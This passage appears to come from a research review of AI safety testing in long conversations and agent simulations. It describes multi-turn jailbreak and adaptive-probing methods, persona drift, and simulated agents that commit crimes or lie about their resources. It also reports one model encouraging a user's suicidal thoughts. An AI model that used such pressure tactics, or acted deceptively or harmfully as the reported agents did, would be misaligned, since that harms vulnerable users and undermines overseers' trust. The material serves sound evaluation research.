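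The theorem doesn't predict that conversations become more dangerous just because they get longer. Wolf and colleagues prove a separate result for conversations, in which the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt because the assistant's replies count too. An early refusal is typical of the good source and makes later refusals more likely. By the same reasoning, an early concession should help the attacker. A tester who keeps going after ten refusals may therefore be less likely to succeed than one who starts a new conversation.

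### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo have tried to calculate when a model's output will turn from good to bad. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) gave a formula for a single attention head, one of the many components that determine how much each earlier word influences the next. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) extended the formula to whole models. The journal *Patterns* published a version in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

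The formula represents the prompt (A), a typical good answer (B) and a typical bad answer (D) as vectors, lists of numbers taken from inside the model. The dot product of two vectors, written A·B, is larger when they point in similar directions and when they are longer. If A·D is greater than A·B, the model gives bad output from the start. Otherwise it begins with good output, which becomes part of the text that influences what comes next. If B·D is greater than B·B, each good phrase pulls the model towards the bad answer, and the output tips after n* good phrases, where

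n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × exp[(A·B − B·B)/T]

T is a scaling constant, and the result is rounded up to a whole number. If B·D is less than B·B, good output can continue without ever tipping. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could in principle create this situation, but they expect that a new topic or an adversarial prompt could undo it.

For a longer conversation, the formula adds a similar term for each earlier piece of text. In Johnson and Huo's two-dimensional example, if two inserted pieces of text lean towards the bad answer, the output tips to the bad answer after one good phrase. If the two pieces lean the other way, the formula gives four good phrases before the output tips (with T set to 1). This could also explain how earlier content hastens or delays a failure.

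They tested the formula on six small models (124 million to 410 million parameters), asking each one whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. A method no better than that guess would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, so this test is weak evidence that the formula adds anything. The May 2026 paper added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21, or 18 out of 19 after excluding two cases close to the boundary.

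The tests used plain language models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has no safety training. They concerned when bad content appears within one answer, which is much easier to predict than the turn at which a modern assistant will fail. The formula also had trouble with negation, because a sentence denying that the Earth is flat shares most of its words with one asserting it. The simplified formula adds up the earlier pieces of text, so it gives the same result whatever their order, but Johnson and Huo found that order can affect a model's answers. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, from July 2026, derives further tipping formulae but also leaves out the part of the model that represents word order.

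Johnson and Huo could only compare the theory with general patterns in other people's results for commercial chatbots, because those chatbots' internal vectors are not public. They point to a study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts were harmful, and argue that how harm varied by topic and grew more severe is consistent with the formula. Many other explanations would also fit these patterns. A developer with access to a model's internals could test the formula properly by comparing its forecast at every turn with the replies that followed. Until someone does this with a current assistant, the formula is an interesting hypothesis about tipping and not yet a usable warning system.

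The experiments show that an answer can turn bad partway through without any randomness. GPT-2's answers did so even when Johnson and Huo set it to choose the most likely word at every step. With that setting, the same conversation would fail at the same point every time, so the hazard describes the tester's uncertainty about which conversations will fail.

### Drift away from the assistant's character

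Developers train a model to write as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, but the underlying model can write as many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) moved from this character during conversations.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it answered the same questions in each role. They averaged the activity across the roles and subtracted that average from the model's activity in its normal character. The result is a direction inside the model, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

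They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. When helping with coding and writing, the tested models stayed close to their normal character. They drifted from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which model played the user. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

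A second experiment tested whether this kind of drift matters for safety. The researchers asked a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions in the second turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant's character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies close to the assistant's character were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

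Lu and colleagues also intervened on the drift directly, by setting a minimum value for the model's position along the axis and pushing its internal activity back whenever it fell below that value. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that drift plays a causal role. But the evidence that the method also prevents harm in long conversations comes from individual case studies.

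The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which suggests that the drift wasn't a gradual decline. They note, however, that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

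If a long conversation is dangerous mainly because it leads people to write certain kinds of messages, testers may be able to reproduce some late failures in a few turns by starting with those messages. They would still need long conversations to find out which messages people end up writing.

### Early assumptions and fading instructions

Models can also go wrong early and never correct themselves. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated conversations in which users gave the details of a task over several turns. Models that took a wrong turn did not recover, and across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received all the details at once. Most of the decline came from less consistent results, and a smaller part came from a drop in the models' best performance.

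Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their abilities but misread what the user wants, and their method for correcting this misreading significantly reduced the decline. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer in a conversation as they would if they had all the details at once, which restored 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The problem therefore comes at least partly from training and may shrink, although Chen and colleagues write that even leading models still had it in 2026.

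All three studies measured how well models did their tasks, so the link to safety is conjecture. An assistant could wrongly conclude at turn 2 that a user has permission to test a company's network, and still be helping on that basis at turn 40. But Laban and Hayashi mainly compared one turn with several. Performance could drop once, when the conversation begins, and then stay level, so the result doesn't show that the hazard keeps rising.

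Another proposal is that the developer's instructions lose influence as they become a smaller share of a growing conversation. Wolf and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since a protective instruction only briefly delayed the change in Llama 2. However, the text that overcame the instruction was chosen to elicit bad behaviour, and ordinary text of the same length might not have done so. In the conversations that Johnson and Huo analysed, length alone predicted almost nothing.

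Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, describe the weakening of earlier constraints as a known risk of long conversations, but their experiment tested a way to train models against attacks. They used conversations of one to ten turns to train two small models that accept images and text, with an attacking program that adapted to each reply. The larger model's average safety score in conversations rose from 24.7 to 64.9, and the remaining failures moved to later turns.

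Delaying a failure is an improvement, but it makes short tests less informative. If training moves a failure from turn 4 to turn 14, a ten-turn test will miss it. A developer who trains and tests on conversations of the same length can't tell whether the failures are gone or now occur after the test ends.

### Users who learn and agents that remember

The risk of failure can rise even if the assistant's behavior doesn't change, because the user may be learning what works. The user keeps that knowledge when starting a new chat, so the risk could rise across a series of short chats even if the assistant doesn't deteriorate during any of them. To detect this, developers would have to follow the same user across conversations and measure risk against the user's total effort.

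Experiments clearly support this explanation when the user is an attacker. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, programs that used feedback from earlier attempts broke defences that fixed attacks had rarely or never beaten. Ordinary users might also learn to get harmful replies without intending to, as when someone who wants reassurance about a false belief gradually discovers which ways of asking bring agreement. The success of deliberate attackers is poor evidence for how often this happens.

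Stored memory is another possible cause of late failure in agents, which carry out tasks with tools. An agent may save notes in one session and read them in the next, so a new conversation is no longer a clean start. If it saves a planted instruction, the instruction could have no effect for weeks, until the agent gets a task to which it applies. The failure would come late even though nothing had weakened. Prompt injection experiments show that planted text can redirect an agent within a single task. The same text could plausibly do so from memory, but estimating the added risk requires tests that continue across sessions and compare agents with and without the stored notes.

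A system of several agents would fail more often than a single agent even if the agents had no influence on one another. If 50 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing in a given turn, the chance that at least one fails in that turn is about 4.9%. Influence could increase this further, because one agent's bad output becomes part of the text that the others continue. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare agents that communicate with the same number of agents working alone.

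## Long simulations of conversations and of agents

Measuring an assistant's hazard at turn 50 requires many conversations at least that long. Human testers are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to leave a person in a mental health crisis talking to a chatbot to see when it fails. Researchers therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person.

### Building and running a simulated user

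One model plays the user. The researcher writes it a profile describing who the user is, what the user wants and how the user talks. A program sends the simulated user's first message to the assistant, returns the assistant's reply, and repeats the exchange until a stopping rule ends the conversation. A judge, usually another model, scores the assistant's replies.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system of this kind for testing how chatbots treat people with mental health problems. The researchers created 30 profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with a distorted belief or approve a risky act. They were looking for subtler failures than responses to direct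 requests for steps towards self-harm, violence or crime, so they told the simulated user not to make such requests. They also told it to plan messages that were likely to make the chatbot fail, so although it talks like a patient, it is trying to cause failures as a red-teamer would.

Small choices in the set-up change what the results mean. A simulated user that follows a script puts the same pressure on every assistant, but it can't react as a real person would. A run that stops at the first failure measures the time to failure but can't show whether the assistant recovers. A judge that reads the whole conversation can notice the replies gradually getting worse, but the earlier text may bias its score for the latest reply.

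### Three open models over 101 messages

Most multi-turn safety tests last three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer conversations. They gave three models that anyone can download two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A simulated user kept pursuing each request whatever the assistant replied, and a filter model called Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

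Their measure of length is depth, the number of messages after the opening request. Depth 1 is the assistant's first reply, depth 11 its sixth and depth 101 its 51st. The table gives the share of replies at each of these depths that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 (turn 6) | Depth 101 (turn 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
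| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for depth 11 come from branching conversations. The assistant wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each of those, and so on, until the tree contained 2,048 paths. Salmani and Lewis grew ten trees for each model and request. A tree of 101-message conversations would be too large to generate, so for these long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths.

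Ten trees, each with two opening replies, contain only 20 first replies. A score of 100% on 20 replies is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 14%, so these models may have been less safe at the start than the table suggests. This uncertainty is too small to account for the later declines.

Most of the decline came in the first six turns, when the share of safe replies, averaged over the six rows, fell from 96% to 49%. It fell further, to 31%, over the next 45. A six-turn test would have exposed the problem in all three models but understated how bad it eventually became.

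Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so these percentages show how many had a safe reply at a given depth, not how many had stayed safe until then. A rate of 40% could mean that 40% of conversations had stayed safe throughout, or that every conversation kept switching between safe and unsafe replies. A conversation with no unsafe replies must have a safe reply at depth 101, so at most 15% to 44% of conversations stayed safe to the end, and the true share could be far smaller.

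In each experiment, the same model played both the assistant and the user, so neither side had a more capable model, but each assistant faced a different opponent. A model that is better at refusing may also be better or worse at attacking, so the table is a poor guide to which of the three models is safest, and Salmani and Lewis don't use it to rank them.

Llama Guard also rated the simulated user's messages. After about depth 30 to 40, it labelled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this to suggest that the earlier conversation influences later replies, which would fit the explanations in the previous section. They add that a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful goal. Once an assistant has started to help, a user may only need to ask it to continue.

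The result also depends on a single judge, Llama Guard, which may be more likely to label a reply unsafe when the preceding conversation is full of harmful requests. That would exaggerate the decline. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this possibility and leave testing with other judges and human reviewers to future work. The experiment shows that a large decline can happen under sustained pressure, but it covers too few cases, with two requests and three fairly small models, to establish how common such declines are.

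### Simulated patients

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, studied a milder kind of failure. They had GPT-5.2 write 50 patient profiles, each with a background, a psychological weak point, a 20-turn plan for raising the pressure and a list of replies that would count as breaches. These included endorsements of self-harm and promises that everything would definitely be fine. Such promises made up about half of all breaches. They would be harmless in many conversations, but repeated reassurance can make an anxiety disorder worse.

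A simulated patient based on each profile talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 in two ways. In static progression, the patient followed its plan regardless of the replies. In adaptive probing, a planner read each reply and directed the next message at whatever weakness had appeared. Conversations ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

The two methods produced breaches in almost the same share of conversations, 87.3% and 88%, but adaptive probing produced them much sooner. The average breach came at turn 9.21 with the fixed plan and at turn 4.64 with adaptive probing. Adaptive probing was clearly faster for every model, by 3.5 turns for Gemini and up to 5.5 for DeepSeek.

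These averages leave out the conversations with no breach. Counting each of those as 20 turns raises the averages to about 10.6 and 6.5 turns, and the true times to failure would be longer still. The gap between the methods stays about the same.

The fixed plans deliberately opened with everyday subjects and left the difficult ones until later. One profile spent its first six turns on small talk about work in a café. Some breaches therefore came late only because the patient hadn't yet raised the difficult subject. The adaptive patients caused breaches in the same assistants in half the time, so much of the delay must have come from the script, and the results don't show that these assistants typically weaken around turn 9.

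Adaptive probing tended to push each conversation towards a single kind of failure, whereas the fixed plans produced more varied failures for the same profile. The adaptive patient would suit a developer who wants to find the first failure quickly, but running both would give a fuller list of things to fix.

The same model, GPT-5.2, wrote the profiles, played the patients, planned the attacks and judged the replies. Any bias in how it represents patients' speech or what counts as a guarantee therefore affects every stage. Cheng and colleagues checked the recorded breaches by hand for a random sample of 20 profiles, which gives some protection against misjudged replies but doesn't test whether the patients were realistic.

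SIM-VAIL covers more assistants and checks its judge more thoroughly. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each of their 30 profiles three times against each of nine models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The judge rated each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Average concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis.

The conversations followed several patterns that the average does not show. Some stayed at low risk throughout, some gradually grew worse, and some became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way. Others became concerning and then recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near the bottom of the scale, with an average score of 1.02, while Grok 4 had the highest average. Except for Grok, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Models also gave less concerning replies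 to simulated users with no psychological vulnerability, even when those users had the same six aims.

One experiment in the study tested whether a bad reply leads to others. The researchers took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more on the ten-point concern scale, replaced it with a safer version, and compared how the conversation continued from each. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the safer version, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed. The effect was small, but it is direct evidence that an assistant's own words can influence its later behaviour. The researchers also found that rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply made that reply much less concerning.

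The stopping rule makes individual conversations harder to interpret. The simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so the worst reply would often be the last one. A conversation can then seem to get steadily worse even if the chatbot was equally likely to fail at every turn. The experiment with replaced replies avoids this problem because both versions continue from the same point.

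Claude models played the users and judged the replies, which might have favoured Anthropic's own chatbots. The researchers therefore tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9, but was still better than the 3.02 that the second-best model received in the original test. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that this rules out favouritism as the explanation. But they didn't retest the other models with GPT-5, and those scores might have changed too. The senior author works for Microsoft, which paid for the human ratings and makes a competing chatbot that the study didn't test.

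### One turn against several

Two assistants can look equally safe on the first turn and behave very differently soon afterwards. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) turned 466 medical questions into four-turn conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini played a user who pressed for a harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Assistant | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
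|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The small difference on turn 1 could easily be due to chance. By turn 4, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often. Claude became safer under pressure, and it pointed out the user's attempts at manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. More turns therefore don't always make an assistant less safe, because they give it more evidence about what the user wants, and some assistants use that evidence to respond more safely.

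The unsafe rate depended heavily on the attacker. With follow-ups written in advance, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate on turn 4 was 58.6%. Letting a model reword the follow-ups without changing their order of tactics barely raised the rate (59.7%), but letting it choose its own tactics raised it to 78.8%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked a copy of itself, the unsafe rate on turn 2 was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% against the weaker attacker, so Claude's apparent resistance to pressure was partly due to the attacker's weakness.

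Sheoran and Hao couldn't follow that stronger attack any further because Claude, the attacker, began to refuse. It declined to write the next message in 7.9% of conversations on turn 2 and 53.9% on turn 4. The program didn't detect these refusals and sent them to the assistant as if a user had written them. The assistant then had nothing harmful to respond to, which made it look safer than it was. Anyone who uses a safety-trained model as an attacker needs to check for such refusals.

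The judge, also GPT-4o-mini, received only the latest message and reply, so it could miss harm spread over several turns. Neither assistant had a system prompt, so a medical product built on either model might behave differently.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, reports a similar early decline in safety. The median safety score across models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. For models specialised in medicine, it fell below 4.

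In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), at the network company Cisco, compared closed commercial models more broadly. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows attack success rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
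| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

Seven of the 15 models, the five Claude models and the two smallest versions of GPT-5.4, changed by less than 15 points. A small change in points can still be large in proportion. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed about five times as often in the multi-turn test as in the single-turn one. Amazon's three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test.

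The table shows that a single-turn score is a poor substitute for a multi-turn score. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra turns, because the two tests used different attacks. Cisco had chosen many of the single prompts for their high success rates, so the Nova models may have been vulnerable to particular tricks in that collection. A fairer test of the effect of length would pursue the same goals in both formats, as Sheoran and Hao did.

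The multi-turn sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. None of the tests included the filters and system prompts of a finished product. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. That is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the tests, but it doesn't explain why some models did so much better than others.

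In Cisco's data, turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it replies, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5% on the same evaluation. A developer who tests a model with reasoning on and then sells it with reasoning off could badly overstate its safety.

### How long a correct answer lasts

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to long conversations, but it measures consistency, not harm. The researchers asked nine models academic questions and kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then challenged that answer up to eight times, for instance by claiming that an expert disagreed. They counted a conversation as failed when the model gave a wrong answer, and as censored if it had not failed after the eighth challenge.

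Across 36,951 turns, a sudden change in the content of the challenges sharply raised the hazard of failure. More cumulative change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which the researchers attribute to models adapting. Alternatively, the conversations most likely to fail may have ended before much change could accumulate.

The researchers also built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure after each turn. It flagged most of the failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. A safety team could try the same method on harmful replies, but it would have to collect new data, because a model that gives up a correct answer about history too easily may still refuse to help with a weapon.

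### Emergence World

Agents can run for days, use tools and affect one another, so a simulation of agents needs a whole environment as well as a user. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment of the same name that the company Emergence AI built. Ten agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Each has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, lasting memories, and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting. Agents lose energy over time and die if they run out.

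The tools also let agents punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. The town's constitution and the agents' instructions forbade this, but nothing enforced the rules. Akkil and colleagues ran five worlds for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four, a single model controlled all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. The crime counts in the table come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own online account.

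| Model controlling the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Stable, with frequent votes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| Mixture of the four | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crimes rose, then levelled off |

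The differences are striking, but the table shows only one run per world, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative from several runs of the same configuration. They report that the general outcome was consistent across runs but the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is best. They also used cheaper versions of some companies' models to save money.

The Claude world had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed cases of deception, which the crime figures don't include. In 18 cases, an agent's claim about its resources contradicted the town's records. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others it had none and asked for some. These are counts, not rates, and the Claude agents had more time to deceive than the Grok agents because they survived the full 15 days.

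The same model behaved differently depending on which other models shared its world. In the all-Grok world, 4.6% of actions broke the rules against violence, theft and arson, compared with 0.4% for the Grok agents in the mixed world. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, or three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and argue that safety depends on the surrounding population as well as the model.

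The evidence for Grok is suggestive, but three offences are a weak basis for concluding that Claude learned bad behaviour from the other agents. The mixed world also changed the roles each model had, from all ten in its own world to only two or three. Agents running the same model varied widely too. Two of the Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 114 and 102 offences, while the third committed three. To isolate the effect of the population, researchers would have to give the same model the same role in several runs of both worlds.

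Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed world levelled off because the behaviour had come to a natural end or because the agents had begun to restrain one another. In Emergence AI's account, the number of crimes stopped rising when seven of the ten agents had died, which suggests a more mundane explanation. The two accounts also give different totals. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 offences, not 352, perhaps because the larger figure includes other acts such as intimidation.

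### An attempt to rebuild the town

Emergence AI published its prompts, agent profiles and logs, but not the program that runs the world, so Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built their own version from the published material for *Guardrails Between Agents*. They used a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available, cut the number of tools to 39, and ran each world for two or three simulated days instead of 15.

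Their version can't confirm that Grok agents are naturally violent, because they adjusted it until it behaved like the original Grok world. They did this partly by rewarding agents for crime and setting the reward high enough to produce at least ten crimes a day. They call the result a re-implementation, not a replication.

It is more useful for showing how much results can vary between runs with the same setup. Three runs with no enforcement had between 0 and 33 crimes and between two and seven survivors. In a later study, where victims could report crimes and a signed record proved who had committed them, five runs under the same rules produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Someone who saw only the last run would have thought the rules worked well.

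These results make the single runs from Emergence World harder to interpret. The ten agents in a town influence one another, so statistically the whole town, like an expert's campaign, is closer to one independent trial. The gap between zero and 683 crimes is so wide that it probably reflects a real difference between the models, especially if unpublished runs looked similar. The gap between 183 and 352 could easily come from chance or from how long the agents lived.

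In the second study's rebuilt town, an agent called Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile, taken from Emergence AI's release, instructed it to create "productive conflict" through "physical confrontations", so much of the violence came from an agent playing its assigned role. But the profile doesn't explain everything in the original experiment. The all-Claude town had the same ten roles and recorded no crimes, and the Gemini agent that played Anchor in the mixed town committed only three.

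Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found that the agents in the original logs appeared to have died from lack of energy, not violence. In their own first study, they blocked every crime in three worlds, and one still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. The all-Grok population may therefore have died out because its agents managed their resources badly, and the violence may have been a separate problem.

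Two of the three researchers designed the security protocol that their studies tested, and all three worked on the rules that blocked the crimes. They registered their plans in advance and published every run, which makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. There is less reason to doubt their finding that runs varied, because it does not promote their product.

### Realism, judges and cost

A simulation can consist entirely of plausible exchanges and still misrepresent how often each kind of user or conversation occurs. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians rated 488 simulated exchanges and judged 80% broadly plausible or apparently genuine, and only 1% clearly artificial. But the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, cautions in its announcement that the results don't estimate how often concerning exchanges happen in ordinary use.

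Simulated users are also unusually persistent. Few people would make the same harmful request for 51 turns without giving up or starting a new chat. Simulations are therefore better for finding out what determined pressure can do than for predicting a typical conversation. Realism is even harder to judge for agents. An agent that manages a company's email can't physically assault anyone, so the crime rate in a simulated town is weak evidence of what that agent would do with a real inbox.

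Automated judges may become stricter or more lenient as a conversation gets longer. False alarms also add up over turns, as they do over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, will flag at least one reply in about a third of safe 20-turn conversations. Developers can check for both problems by having people label a sample of early and late replies without knowing which is which.

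Clinicians in the SIM-VAIL study also disagreed a good deal with one another about what was concerning. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician's rating and the judge's, so the judge agreed with a clinician about as closely as another clinician did. Two different judge models agreed far more closely (0.91), which shows that they apply similar standards but doesn't show that those standards are right.

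Judges are more reliable when they can check a claim against a record. In the mixed town of Emergence World, a model flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but the town's records confirmed only 12. Seven of the flags were wrong, some of them on truthful reports of a theft or a fire, and nine could not be checked. Tests of agents that handle money or files could check claims the same way, since the system records what the agent did.

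Long conversations cost disproportionately more to run than short ones because the assistant has to process all the earlier text each time it replies. If every turn is equally long and the system stores none of its earlier work, a hundred-turn conversation requires about 92 times as much reading as a ten-turn one. Storing intermediate results can reduce this, but the cost of long runs still limits what researchers do. Hyland-Wood and colleagues shortened their worlds to fit their budget, which allowed them to do 79 main runs.

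### Predicting long runs from short ones

Given these costs, developers would like to predict long runs from short ones. A single turn is not enough. In the medical test, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost level on the first turn, but after the second their unsafe rates were 77.7% and 28.3%. In the experiment by Salmani and Lewis, most of the decline over 51 turns had happened by the sixth. These results suggest that a few turns with a capable, adaptive attacker can reveal many of the weaknesses that a long conversation would.

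Short tests are less reliable when the cause of a failure takes time to develop. An attacker can raise a difficult subject on turn 2 instead of turn 12, but can't as easily compress two weeks of stored memories, alliances and dwindling resources into a short test. Akkil and colleagues report that their five worlds had visibly diverged within the first week, and they consider early prediction a realistic goal. Their evidence is encouraging but limited, because two of the five populations had already died by then and the researchers identified the early signs after they knew how each world had ended.

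To test a forecasting method properly, researchers would write down a forecast after the first few turns or days and then compare it with new runs that weren't used to develop the method. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested their models on conversations they had set aside, though only for wrong answers and over eight challenges. For harmful behaviour over hundreds of turns, researchers would need to repeat each run many times, because the rebuilt town produced anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes under the same rules. A forecast would have to give a range of outcomes, and a single long run couldn't show whether that range was right.

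## How the coverage of red-teaming is assessed

Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, attack types, users and conditions that a test has reached. Testers know what they tried, but they cannot calculate this share because nobody has a complete list of the ways an assistant can fail. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) states that red-teaming "cannot guarantee complete coverage". Testers therefore measure coverage against a substitute for the complete list, and the meaning of a coverage figure depends on which substitute they chose.

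### Counting combinations

The simplest substitute is a grid. The organisers choose the dimensions that matter, list the values along each one and count the combinations. Ten harms, eight attack types, six languages and three conversation lengths give 10 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 1,440 cells. If each prompt belongs to one cell, 500 prompts reach at most 500 cells, or 35%. If the prompts were distributed at random, some would share a cell, and they would reach about 29%. People who keep returning to the harms and attack types they know best would probably reach fewer.

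These percentages may make coverage look worse than it is, because not every failure depends on all four dimensions. If a failure needs only a particular harm in a particular language, testers can find it without trying every attack type and conversation length. A planned set of 80 prompts can include every pair of values at least once, and 480 can include every combination of three. Software engineers often plan tests this way. So 500 prompts could miss 65% of the cells and still include every three-way combination, but only if the organisers chose them for that purpose.

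A filled cell in the coverage grid shows only that somebody sent at least one prompt of that description. At 95% confidence, a single harmless response leaves the upper limit on the cell's harm rate at 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 independent prompts per cell without a failure, or about 85,000 for the whole grid. An empty cell provides no direct evidence, though results from neighbouring cells may help if there is reason to think the assistant behaves similarly in both.

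The percentage also depends on how finely the organisers divide the grid. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a safety test called S-Eval that distinguishes more than 100 sub-risks. Replacing the ten harms in the example with 100 would increase the number of cells to 14,400, and the same 500 prompts would reach at most 3.5% of them.

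Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into increasingly fine categories and found that a growing share of the recordings fell into categories with few examples. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of observed combinations to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With an even finer division, about 95% of recordings belonged to combinations with fewer than five examples.

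A coarse grid of cases can make coverage look better than it is, as Pal and colleagues point out, but a fine enough grid can make a test look inadequate. It makes sense to separate two cases only if the assistant might plausibly behave differently in them, and the organisers should explain how they judged this.

Counting cells also gives a rare, trivial failure the same weight as a common, serious one. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each cell by how often it occurs in use and how much damage a failure there would do. The idea suits red-teaming, but a developer would have to estimate how often attackers will try each combination, which is much harder than counting recordings from a sensor.

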